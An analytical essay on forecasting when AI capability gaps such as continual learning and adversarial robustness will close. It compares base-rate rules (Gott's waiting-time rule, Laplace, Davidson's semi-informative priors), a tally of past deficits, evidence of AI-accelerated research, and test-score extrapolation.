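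Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find lots of failures within a day if they had unrestricted access to GPT-4. Alexander declined in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* because he expected them to succeed. They therefore agreed that the errors were getting rarer and that plenty would remain, but disagreed about whether the remaining errors showed a single fault that scaling would never fix.

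A commenter on the GPT-4 post argued that if some class of problems will stay hard, somebody should be able to build a benchmark from it on which models keep struggling year after year. The ARC tests are a fair attempt at this, since the organisers keep some of the puzzles hidden and write new ones, and models stopped struggling with them. Marcus guessed that it might take three paragraphs to break GPT-4, where one had been enough for GPT-3. The amount of text needed to break a model could be measured, and if it keeps growing, then at some point the fault stops mattering for most jobs, whether or not it is still there.

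In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus also objected to Alexander's description of him as thinking that GPT's failures "prove" statistical AI to be a dead end. He had only treated them as evidence. This position is easier to defend, and fifteen correct answers don't refute it, but it gives weaker support to the conclusion that a gap will last for decades.

### Gaps that stayed open

Other gaps fit Marcus's account much better. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, after training a small network on sums that involved adding one and then on sums that involved adding two. As the network learned the second set, it lost the ability to do the first. Thirty-seven years later, developers still mostly avoid the problem by freezing a model's weights after release.

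Adversarial examples date from the end of 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues made changes all over a picture of a school bus that were too slight for a person to notice, and an image classifier labelled it an ostrich. Marcus (2020) shows in *The Next Decade in AI* that a sentence planted in a passage can similarly fool a language model, and complains that robustness has eluded the field from the beginning. In 2023 he and the computer scientist Stuart Russell were still citing such attacks, this time against KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human.

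Language models give confident false answers less often than they used to, but they still give them. Marcus and Davis wrote in 2020 that one could never really trust what GPT-3 wrote. A lower error rate addresses part of that complaint. The rest of it remains, because models still can't reliably distinguish their correct answers from their fabricated ones.

Whether the deficit in sample efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples, has closed depends on whether training data count as examples. Marcus called deep learning "data hungry" in 2018. In ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions per level as the typical person, so it learned a new game from less experience than people did. But it had already trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde counts training data and regards sample efficiency as the most important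 problem in AI today. Vakde trained a small network from scratch on the ARC puzzles alone, in an hour and a half on a gaming graphics card. It solved 44% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

The argument over driverless cars is about how much human help to allow. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2021) reviews forecasts he had published three years earlier. In October 2020, Waymo had opened a taxi service to the public in Chandler, Arizona, with nobody at the wheel. Brooks refused to count it as driverless because remote staff still watched over the cars, and Waymo would not say that each staff member handled more than one car. Waymo has since expanded to several large American cities. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Brooks (2026) still writes of self-driving cars as something that may succeed or be abandoned, and he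 names the rate of human intervention as the key metric.

### Counting the cases

The following table illustrates what became of eleven deficits that people argue about, though hundreds of others would also qualify. Each deficit had to involve a task that people can do, and a researcher had to have named it in print by December 2023 with a test or worked examples. The cut-off gives every entry at least three years to close. An entry counts as closed when somebody reports that an AI system has, by whatever means, matched people on the original test or reached its pass mark.

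| Deficit | Named | Closed | Years open | What closed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new material without forgetting the old | 1989 | Still open | 37+ | |
| Winograd schemas | 2011 | 2019 | 8 | Large language models, trained further on similar sentences |
| Resisting adversarial examples | Dec 2013 | Still open | 13 | |
| Learning from as little data as people | Jan 2018 | Still open | 8.9+ | |
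| Driving without human help, even remote | Jan 2018 | Still open | 8.9+ | |
| ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | Nov 2019 | Dec 2024 | 5.1 | Reasoning before answering |
| Marcus's GPT-2 prompts | Jan 2020 | Mar 2023 | 3.1 | Newer, larger models |
| Marcus and Davis's GPT-3 prompts | Aug 2020 | Mar 2023 | 2.6 | Newer, larger models |
| Not stating falsehoods with confidence | Aug 2020 | Still open | 6.3+ | |
| Planning with blocks, in text | Jun 2022 | Sep 2024 | 2.2 | Reasoning before answering |
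| Combining objects in a picture | Jun 2022 | Jun 2025 | 3.0 | Newer image generators |

Six of the eleven gaps have closed, after an average of four years. Three of the eleven, or 27%, closed within three years. Counting only the six closed gaps would raise that share to half, which overstates the chance of closing within three years because it leaves out the five gaps that are still open. Those five are censored cases, meaning that only a minimum for their lifetime is known.

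That figure is sensitive to small decisions. The bet on image composition, which Alexander won in June 2025, falls within the three-year limit by only days. If it had missed, the share would be 18%. Marcus's GPT-2 prompts miss the limit by about two months, but they would have closed in June 2022 if a majority of right answers had been enough. Waymo's service in Chandler opened less than three years after Brooks published his forecasts, so it also counts if it is accepted as driverless. Including both the prompts and Waymo's service would raise the share to 45%.

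Two recent gaps, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, closed in under two years, and adding them would raise the share from 3 in 11 to 5 in 13, or 38%. But a list that includes recent gaps only if they have already closed will always overstate how fast gaps close. It also has to include recent gaps that are still open, such as continual learning, which Patel raised in June 2025. That gap has been open for 18 months, and nobody knows whether it will last three years.

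The standard method for such cases, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, uses each one for as long as anyone has been able to watch it. At every closure it takes the share of cases under observation that stayed open, and then it multiplies these shares together. With the three recent cases there are 14 in all. ARC-AGI-3 closed first, leaving 13 of 14 open. Continual learning then drops out at 18 months, so 12 remain under observation, and four of these close before the three-year mark. The share still open at three years is

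13/14 × 11/12 × 10/11 × 9/10 × 8/9 ≈ 0.62

so about 38% close. One young case hardly changes the answer, but a realistic list would have dozens of them.

### Who gets onto the list

Even a careful count can mislead if the cases in it differ from the gap in question. Critics name what is unsolved at the time of writing, and the easy gaps tend to close first, so those that remain are harder on average. Suppose a hundred gaps are open, half with a 50% chance of closing in any year and half with a 2% chance. After five years, about 53 will have closed. All but one or two of the remaining 47 will be the hard kind, and fewer than 4% of the 47 will close in the sixth year, far fewer than the record of the first five years would suggest.

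The ARC tests are evidence against relying too much on this. The organisers built each new version from tasks that current models could not do, which should have selected for difficulty, yet the gap on each version closed faster than on the one before. The new versions may not have been harder in the relevant way. ARC Prize itself says that the games in its third test are closed-ended and entirely predictable, unlike the real world. Or the field may have sped up enough to make up for the added difficulty, since far more money was going into AI in 2026 than in 2019.

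People also remember selectively. They retell the story of the trophies and the cookies because it has an ending. They seldom mention a failure that someone reported in 2020 and nobody ever fixed, or one that disappeared before anyone had built an argument on it. Omitting the first kind makes closure look too likely, and omitting the second makes it look too slow. We can't tell from the famous cases which effect is larger.

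Published research on limitations might provide a fairer sample. In *LLLMs*, Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched almost 250,000 papers from January 2022 to March 2025, using keywords and then a language model, and found 14,648 that discuss the limitations of language models. Reasoning came up most often, followed by generalisation, hallucination, bias and security. Somebody could draw two hundred limitations at random from the 2022 papers, record what each paper tested, and repeat the tests on today's models. This would take a few weeks and provide better evidence than collecting anecdotes.

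The survey's counts can't replace that work, because they measure how much attention a topic gets. "Reasoning" can remain the most popular topic for years while models pass one reasoning test after another, since researchers file each new failure under the same heading. The sample would also be skewed, because researchers who have a method to offer will tend to pick limitations that it can fix. When Kostikova and colleagues had people read 445 of the papers, 277 mentioned a limitation, and 169 of those did so only briefly, for instance to justify a new method. Bias and security are serious problems, but they aren't really abilities that people have and machines lack.

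### Which cases to compare with

The estimate depends more on the choice of reference class (the past cases used to judge the odds in a new one) than on anything in the arithmetic. Six of the eleven deficits in the table are failures on a particular test or list of questions, and all six have closed, three of them within three years. The other five are general abilities that AI systems lack, and none of those deficits has closed.

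Some of this contrast comes from the definitions. A test has a pass mark, but nobody has specified how reliable a system must be to count as robust, so a general ability can stay on the list however much it improves. Finding no closures in five cases also doesn't mean that the chance of closure is zero. If each had a 25% chance of closing within three years, there would be a 24% chance that none of them did. Still, the pattern is what Marcus would predict, because developers can get a system past a fixed set of questions in ways that don't help it with the next set.

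Problems that have been open for decades are another class, and they do sometimes close. Charniak's story about the top went unsolved for 51 years. Chess took 40, counting from 1957, when the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted a computer champion, to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. For a problem that takes 40 to 50 years, the chance that a given three-year stretch contains the solution is about 6% to 8%. Leaving out the problems that never closed tends to make this estimate too high, but it may also be too low for recent years, when most of the effort and computing power arrived.

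Continual learning could go into any of these classes, depending on how it is defined. If it means a score on Asawa and colleagues' benchmark, it is a failure on a test, and the record suggests roughly an even chance that it will close within three years. If it means training a network on new material without losing the old, it has been an unsolved problem since 1989. The six-month trial in twenty offices falls in between. It has a pass mark, so it can close, but no developer could prepare for it by studying a list of known questions, and passing would require much the same general ability Patel finds missing. A starting estimate well below one half seems right for the trial, and zero out of five is a reason to go below the table's overall 27%.

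### The dates that optimists missed

People who predicted success have a poor record on dates, as critics do on particular tests. Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original sources for many early AI forecasts. Simon predicted a computer chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 13 and 30 years. In 1962 he predicted that machines would take over the most difficult problems of science by 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take a decade. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

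Their optimism was common. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and another 32% expected them within 20 to 50 years. The last of those dates passed in 2022, so about three in five respondents were too optimistic.

Muehlhauser also warns against making the record look worse than it is. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. People often quote this as a forecast of human-level AI, but in the same passage he expected people to keep their advantage in jobs that involve rough physical surroundings or dealing with others face to face. A 1970 article in *Life* reported that Minsky had promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he vehemently denied having said it. People repeat wild predictions, like overturned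 criticisms, because they make good stories.

The record for driverless cars is harder to dismiss, because it comes from a list made before the predictions came due. In March 2017 Brooks saved a web page of 21 predictions, many of them from car companies. By January 2021 twelve had come due, and all twelve had failed. Elon Musk promised in 2019 that a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020, but there were none at the end of that year. Brooks did not accept the pandemic as an excuse, because he was arguing that forecasters always underestimate the unexpected. He attributed the delay to unusual road situations and to some fairly common ones that developers had not mastered.

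Either record alone would mislead, because AI systems have tended to pass tests sooner than critics expected, while useful general abilities have arrived later than their developers promised. Driverless cars show both patterns. Within three years of Brooks's forecasts, driverless taxis were carrying members of the public, but Waymo was then aiming for only a hundred rides a week. The deficit was closed if it meant driving without a person at the wheel, but the service was still too small to replace taxi drivers.

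## Turning waiting time and research effort into a rate

A forecaster can use simple rules to convert a deficit's age, or the amount of work done on it, into a probability that it will close. For continual learning, these rules give probabilities from about 6% to 67% over the next three years, depending mainly on what the forecaster counts and when the count starts.

### The waiting-time rule

Suppose a problem has been open for t years and will stay open for T years in all. Somebody who comes across it, knowing nothing else, has no reason to think they have arrived near the beginning of its life or near the end. So the share of its life that has already passed, t/T, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The problem closes within r more years if T is less than t + r, which is the same as t/T being greater than t/(t + r). The chance of that is

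P(closed within r more years) = 1 − t/(t + r) = r/(r + t)

A problem that has been open for ten years therefore has an even chance of closing within another ten. It has a one-in-four chance of closing within t/3 years, which here is three years and four months. The distribution has a heavy tail, since a quarter of ten-year-old problems would still be open after 30 more years and a tenth after 90.

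The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published this argument in 1993. He illustrated it with the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old when he visited it in 1969. The rule gave a 71% chance that the wall would come down within 20 years of his visit, and it came down in 1989. Under "Lindy's law", a looser version of the same idea, a play or book that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again.

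Pierre-Simon Laplace had reached nearly the same formula two centuries earlier, when he estimated the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. His rule of succession assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial every value of that chance is equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance of at least one success in the next r trials is r/(r + n + 1). Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied this rule to AGI. Counting each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 as a failed trial gives n = 64 at the start of 2020, so the chance of AGI within the next 16 years is 16/81, or about 20%. The waiting-time rule gives 16/80, or 20%. The extra 1 in Laplace's denominator matters even less if each trial is a month.

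Both rules give poor estimates for recently reported deficits. If someone reported a deficit yesterday, the waiting-time rule gives it an even chance of closing by tomorrow. This rule may also be too optimistic for somewhat older deficits. Eight deficits in the earlier table lasted more than three years. The rule predicts that four of them would close in the next three years, but two did. Eight cases are too few to reject the rule.

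### Alexander's estimate for the next paradigm

In May 2026 Scott Alexander used the rule against missing-ingredient arguments. His Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* answers people who say AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore too far off to worry about. Alexander grants the need for the sake of argument and asks how long a new paradigm would take.

Alexander observes that sceptics differ on how far back the field would have to go. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning (training networks with many layers), thinks the first AGIs may still use deep learning, though not language models. Gary Marcus expects them to combine deep learning with something else. Alexander therefore makes two estimates. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017, nine years before he wrote, so he estimates that an equally large advance will take another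 nine years at the median, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, so his median for an advance on that scale is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it comes within about five.

These figures show that "needs a new paradigm" doesn't imply "not in our lifetimes". But they don't make the persistence premise unlikely over a few years. The same rule gives a 69% chance (9/13) that no advance on the scale of the transformer arrives in the next four years.

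Using only the latest gap between advances also ignores the information in earlier gaps. Alexander's list of landmarks has neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, deep learning in 2010 and the transformer in 2017. Counting from 1955, three further advances arrived in 71 years, or about one every 24 years. At that rate, the chance of another within three years is 12%. This rate may be too low for the present because the field was tiny for much of that time.

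There is also a delay between inventing a method and getting the benefit. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Alexander thinks the delay would be much shorter next time, because developers spent most of those five years building up computing power that they now have.

### When the clock started

For continual learning, the answer depends heavily on the start date. Counting from 1989, when McCloskey and Cohen described catastrophic forgetting, the problem is 37 years old and has a 3/40, or 7.5%, chance of closing within three more years. Another natural start date is late 2022, when ChatGPT gave companies a commercial reason to want models that learn from their users. That makes the problem four years old and the chance 3/7, or 43%. Counting from Patel's first essay in June 2025 gives 67%.

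The right start date depends on the definition of the gap. For catastrophic forgetting, it is hard to argue for a date later than 1989. A recent date is easier to defend for the trial in twenty offices, because before 2022 no AI system was good enough at office work for its failure to learn on the job to be what held it back. But a forecaster can give almost any old problem a recent start date by arguing that conditions have changed. One safeguard is to use the later date for every gap that the same change affected. ChatGPT also made confident falsehoods and adversarial attacks commercially important, and four years later both of those gaps are still open too.

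The same rule thus suggests that a new paradigm is fairly close and that an old gap will last. Both can be true if the next paradigm leaves the gap open. Deep learning and the transformer both arrived after 1989, and neither cured catastrophic forgetting. By Laplace's rule, after two failures the chance that the next advance of that size cures it is 1/4. Multiplying this by Alexander's 25% chance of such an advance within three years gives about 6%, close to the 7.5% estimate based on elapsed years. The close match is partly luck, but any argument that a coming paradigm will bring a particular ability needs this multiplication.

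### Counting effort instead of years

A year of waiting is better evidence of difficulty if many people were working on the problem. Far more money and computing power went into AI in 2026 than in 1992, yet the calendar gives both years the same weight. The simplest repair puts effort in place of time:

P = new effort / (new effort + old effort)

Effort might mean researcher-years or the cost of experiments. If the cumulative total doubles every d years, then after r years it has grown by a factor of 2^(r/d), and the formula becomes

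P = 1 − 2^(−r/d)

The chance of closure within three years is 65% if the doubling time is two years, 34% if it is five and 19% if it is ten. The two-year doubling time is only an illustration. The result no longer depends on whether the start date is 1989 or 2022, but it now depends on a growth rate that somebody has to measure.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* reached the same conclusion by considering people instead of work. If the number of people interested in the timing of AI grows exponentially, a randomly chosen one of them should expect to live about one doubling time before the end.

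This rule has a serious flaw: it gives a gap an even chance of closing during each doubling of effort, however many doublings have already failed. If effort on catastrophic forgetting had doubled every two years since 1989, 18 doublings would have passed without success, which under this rule has a probability of about 1 in 260,000. So either effort grew much more slowly, or the chance of closing the gap during each doubling is much less than even.

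We can account for past failures by treating each doubling of research effort as one of Laplace's trials. After 18 doublings without success, the chance of success in the next one and a half doublings, which take three years, is 1.5/(1.5 + 19), or 7%. This is again close to the estimate based on calendar years, because steady doublings come at regular intervals. If effort has doubled only ten times since 1989 but now doubles every two years, the three-year chance is 12%.

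Treating doublings as equal also means that an hour of work today counts for much less than an hour in 1989. This is roughly the objection that ideas get harder to find, because researchers try the easy ones first and each later improvement takes more work. The size of the effect is unknown for any particular gap, but it can be large. If progress towards a solution grows only with the square root of effort, the 65% in the example falls to 41%.

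Alexander replies that fields also gain researchers as they age, so the time between advances tends to stay about constant. He thinks the number of AI researchers has grown faster than in any earlier science and that AI will add more, so he treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait. His reply works for the field as a whole but is less convincing for one neglected problem, since new researchers may all work on something else.

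### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and his main complaint about Laplace's rule was its starting point. Before anyone has tried, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year. Hardly anyone would have said that about AGI in 1956. He kept Laplace's method of learning from failure and made its hidden assumptions into four inputs that a forecaster has to choose:

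- the first-trial probability, or how likely success seemed in the first trial, before any evidence of failure
- the number of virtual successes, which controls how fast repeated failure lowers the estimate
- the start date, before which failure says little
- the definition of a trial, such as a year, or a fixed percentage increase in researcher-years or computing power

With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/X, the chance of success within r more trials, after t failures, is

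P = r/(r + t + X − 1)

This is the waiting-time rule with X − 1 years added to the problem's age. At the outset, the forecaster would have given even odds of success within about X years. Laplace's rule is the case where X = 2.

For AGI, Davidson favoured an X between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as his central value. With yearly trials since 1956, the central value gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. The central estimate rose to 8% when he counted researcher-years instead, and to 15% when he counted computing power, because he expected both to grow quickly. After averaging over these versions and allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible, he ended at about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. He meant this as a starting point for 2021, to be adjusted with other evidence.

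The formula works equally well for a single deficit. In the earlier table of eleven deficits, half had closed after about eight years, which suggests X = 8. The following table gives the chance that the continual learning deficit closes within three years.

| Clock starts | Years open | Waiting-time rule | Davidson's formula, X = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989, catastrophic forgetting described | 37 | 7.5% | 6% |
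| Late 2022, ChatGPT released | 4 | 43% | 21% |
| June 2025, Patel's first essay | 1.5 | 67% | 26% |

The added years lower the estimates for a young problem but barely change the estimate for an old one, so the start date matters less.

Anyone who cannot decide between start dates can average over them using Davidson's method. If 1989 and 2022 begin with equal weight, each weight is then multiplied by the chance, given that start date, that the problem would still be open today. With X = 8, that chance is 7/44 for 1989 and 7/11 for 2022. The later date therefore ends up with four times the weight, and the combined chance of closure within three years is 18%. The starting weights have to be sensible, because the method favours recent start dates, even implausible ones, since they make the failure so far unsurprising.

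Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors* explains the model as a series of yearly attempts, each with the same unknown chance of success. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, called the approach useless because there is no clear first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability. Research doesn't consist of independent yearly attempts, but Davidson's formula doesn't require it to. He points out that the formula is equivalent to a probability distribution over the total time or effort a problem will take, which a forecaster can judge directly. In the example, the formula amounts to claiming that half of such gaps close within eight years.

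It is more useful to worry about where X comes from. Davidson found that the first-trial probability affected his answer more than any other input, and he based it on loosely comparable technologies and common sense. He also concluded that an estimate below about 5% for AGI by 2036 had to come from a belief, held before the research began, that the problem would take hundreds or thousands of years, and not mainly from the decades of failure. Similarly, someone who gives the continual learning deficit a 1% chance of being closed within three years needs a reason beyond the deficit's age. If the count starts in 1989, a 1% chance requires an X of about 260.

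### How large an advance the gap needs

The rules so far have not used what researchers know about the problem. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, October 2025) sorts the remaining deficits by the size of advance each would need. Khoja had helped write a definition of AGI based on ten broad human abilities, by which GPT-4 was 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 was 57%. The essay looks at the abilities where the models lost points and divides future advances into routine research and engineering, "standard breakthroughs" like the first reasoning models of 2024, and paradigm shifts on the scale of the pretrained transformer.

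The table adds rough rates, using the dates on Alexander's list of landmarks.

| Size of advance | How often one arrives | Chance of at least one in three years | Deficits assigned to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine research and engineering | All the time | Almost certain | Visual reasoning, intuitive physics, hearing, speed, visual and auditory working memory, hallucination |
| Standard breakthrough | About every two years since 2022 | 57–78% | Continual learning |
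| Paradigm shift | Every 9 to 24 years | 12–25% | None |

For the standard breakthrough, the lower figure comes from applying the waiting-time rule to the two and a quarter years since o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The higher figure assumes a steady rate of one breakthrough every two years, based on chatbots in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. Routine work is sure to produce an advance, so the useful rate is how quickly scores on the relevant test are rising.

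A breakthrough of the right size may still be the wrong breakthrough. If such advances arrive at a rate of λ a year and a share q of them would close the gap in question, then

P(closed within r years) = 1 − e^(−λqr)

At one advance every two years, this gives a 53% probability of closing the gap within three years if half of such advances would close it, and 26% if only one in five would. Chatbots and reasoning models both left continual learning unsolved, so Laplace's rule puts q, the share of advances that would close the gap, at 1/4 and the probability at 31%. Two cases are little evidence for estimating q, and it could be higher now because the laboratories are working on the problem. Khoja and Hiscott cite comments by the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2025 about the need for better memory or ways to get it.

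Khoja and Hiscott had good evidence for some of the routine deficits. On part of a test of spatial reasoning called SPACE, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. On MindCube, a test of spatial memory, the same two models scored 38.8% and 59.7%. Khoja and Hiscott also thought that ordinary improvements in perception would solve the ARC puzzles, and Poetiq's success on ARC-AGI-2 followed within about two months.

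Other placements have much less evidence behind them. The best models were barely above chance on IntPhys 2, which asks whether the events in a video are physically possible, and LeCun has argued that this ability may need more fundamental advances. Khoja and Hiscott still assigned it to routine engineering, reasoning that general progress lifts many abilities at once. They also assigned hallucination to routine engineering, because Anthropic's models hallucinated much less than OpenAI's. That difference shows that the error rate can fall, but not that known methods will bring it down to the human rate.

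How continual learning is classified matters most, and the essay calls it the most uncertain of the gaps. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on it, so there was no trend to extrapolate. The case for a standard breakthrough rather than a paradigm shift was that companies were working on the problem and Dario Amodei saw many ideas close to existing ones that might solve it. But the size of an advance is much easier to judge after it has happened. Before September 2024, someone could reasonably have put reliable planning in the same class as continual learning or the one above it.

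A forecaster who is unsure which class a deficit belongs to can spread the probability over the classes. Suppose the chance of closing the continual learning deficit within three years is 60% if routine work is enough, 31% if it needs a standard breakthrough and 6% if it needs a paradigm shift. Weights of 10%, 50% and 40% give an overall chance of 24%. Moving 20 points of weight from the standard breakthrough to the paradigm shift lowers this to 19%, so the estimate is less sensitive to the classification than people who argue over it might expect.

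### Research done by AI

All of these rates come from years in which people did nearly all the research. If AI now does much of it, three years could contain as much progress as six or ten used to.

The most direct evidence is about Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks from August to October 2026 studying the company's internal data and interviewing around 15 employees. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing research, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from growing.

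*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old speed, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz adds that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, but that the internal models rule this out.

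If research on continual learning speeds up by a factor s and stays at that speed, an 18% chance of closure within three years becomes 1 − 0.82^s. That is 20% at METR's lowest figure of 1.1, 24% at 1.4, 33% at 2 and 44% at 2.9. These chances would be higher if the speed-up kept growing, and lower if companies chose to slow down. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a September essay in which Amodei urged the industry to slow down.

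Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much help researchers must be getting for overall progress to double. Progress comes from more computing power for training as well as better algorithms, so algorithmic progress has to run perhaps two to three times as fast. Better algorithms require both labour and computing power for experiments. If these two inputs matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Improvements also get harder to find as they accumulate, and Cotra's final guess is that labour has to rise about ten times, close to the twelve times that Anthropic staff report informally.

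These figures can support either side of a forecast about continual learning. They show how much extra labour it takes to double the speed of progress, which quantifies the objection that ideas get harder to find. They also show that AI has so far supplied that extra labour, at least at Anthropic.

AI agents are much better at some research tasks than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates that the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code for running models. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, which covers an earlier report by the company, notes that high-level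 planning made up little of the agents' work. People chose what to do, and several agents worked on the pieces at once. This kind of help speeds up testing ideas for continual learning more than it helps researchers come up with them.

### Mathematical proofs and learning methods

Mathematics is the clearest case of a past rate ceasing to hold. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months to December 2026, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. If a typical problem on the list had been open for 40 years, the waiting-time rule would have given it a 1.2% chance of being resolved in half a year, which implies about one resolution among the hundred. For the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, the chance would have been 0.3%. A forecast made in spring 2026 from the age of these problems would have been too low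 by a factor of more than twenty.

OpenAI's release of 6 October suggests why this went so fast. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and published 372 results. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Of the results, 42% had a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A model that fails on nine problems in ten is very useful under these conditions, because the failures cost little and the checker can reject bad proofs before anyone reads them.

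A new learning method takes much more time and computing power to check than a conjecture. A method that works in a small network may fail in a large one, so convincing evidence requires training a large model and tracking what it forgets over weeks or months of varied work. Researchers also have to decide what to measure, whereas a conjecture comes with an exact statement of what would settle it. Nobody can try 4,000 learning methods at full scale, because each trial takes computing power from other projects. Cotra's calculation allows for this limit by treating experiments as a separate input.

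Still, parts of the problem are closer to mathematics than this suggests. A full run of Continual Learning Bench costs tens of dollars, so AI agents could test thousands of memory designs and keep whichever scored best. AI research therefore seems most likely to help close the deficit sooner through scaffolding. Methods that change the weights would benefit less at first, although early experiments on small models are cheap. Testing so many memory designs could select ones that do well only on the benchmark's six tasks, but the office trial would expose this.

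Mathematical AI also does more than check cases one by one. Leech and colleagues report that 21% of OpenAI's results were counterexamples and most were general proofs. Finding a general proof takes something like inventing a method. It is doubtful whether this ability extends from methods that a computer can check in minutes to methods that only long experience can test.

### A paradigm that nobody has found

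Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of system than language models, one closer to the learning algorithm of the human brain. His main evidence is that the brain's basic design can learn almost everything people do. Eight billion people share that design, and one who wants to become an industrial designer can learn how without a team of engineers to prepare them for the job. If he is right, the lack of continual learning is a sign that language models are missing something larger, and Khoja and Hiscott have placed this deficit a class too low.

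Such a valuable algorithm could be within reach even though nobody has discovered it yet. Byrnes accepts that technologies with enormous profit potential rarely arrive by sudden breakthroughs that people could have made many years earlier, but he gives examples where this happened. Wheeled suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat that drew attention in 2025 needed no advance in science. His other examples are Bitcoin and, more tentatively, nuclear chain reactions.

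It would be hard to predict when such a paradigm will arrive using any of the rules above. They need a start date or a measure of relevant effort, and most AI spending goes to language models, which he thinks contributes little. Test scores might give no warning either, because he thinks that once the new approach does anything impressive that existing systems can't, superintelligence may be only 0 to 30 person-years of work away, which thirty researchers could do in a year.

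One argument against such a sudden arrival is that inventions usually work badly before they work well. Developers would probably find a weaker or less efficient version first, run it on enormous computers and combine it with language models. Go programs took years to improve from amateur to champion level, and the early versions of AlphaGo learned partly by imitating human games. Byrnes doubts that imitation would help a brain-like system, and he thinks its parts may be of little use until all the essential ones are in place.

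Past waiting times may also mislead here because, as Alexander argues in his essay, laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models still improve with scale. If scaling stalled, he expects a few months of confusion while they tried existing proposals. The closure rate for a gap that needs a new paradigm could therefore stay low for years, then rise sharply once the present approach stopped producing improvements. To some extent this rise has already happened for continual learning, which laboratories want now whether or not scaling continues.

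## Extrapolating test scores, and where that fails

When AI systems already get part of a test right, their scores over time give a more direct estimate of the closure rate than the age of the gap does. A forecaster chooses a test of the deficit, plots each model's score against its release date, fits a curve and finds the date when the curve reaches the human level. The uncertainty in the slope gives a probability for each date.

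### Two scores, two curves

Khoja and Hiscott's SPACE scores for spatial reasoning are 43.8% for GPT-4o in May 2024, 70.8% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 88.9% for the average person. The models gained 27 points in 15 months, or 1.8 points a month. At that pace, the remaining 18.1 points would take another ten months, so a straight line reaches the human average in June 2026.

The same line passes 100% around the end of December 2026, which is impossible. Scores usually rise more slowly near the top, where only the hardest questions are left. Forecasters therefore often plot log-odds instead of percentages. The odds of a right answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong, so they are 1 at a score of 50% and 9 at 90%. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

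L = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds, L, are 0 at a score of 50% and have no upper or lower limit. Raising L in steps of 1 takes the score from 50% to 73%, then 88%, then 95%. A straight line in log-odds is therefore an S-shaped curve in percentages, which flattens as it approaches 100%.

In log-odds, the two SPACE scores are −0.25 and 0.89, and the human average is 2.08. The models gained 1.14 in 15 months and had 1.19 left to gain. At that rate, they would reach the human average in about 16 more months, in December 2026. If a model could get a quarter of the questions right by guessing, the log-odds should measure only the performance above that level, which shortens the estimate to about 13 months. Anyone can now check all of these forecasts by running a current model on the same questions.

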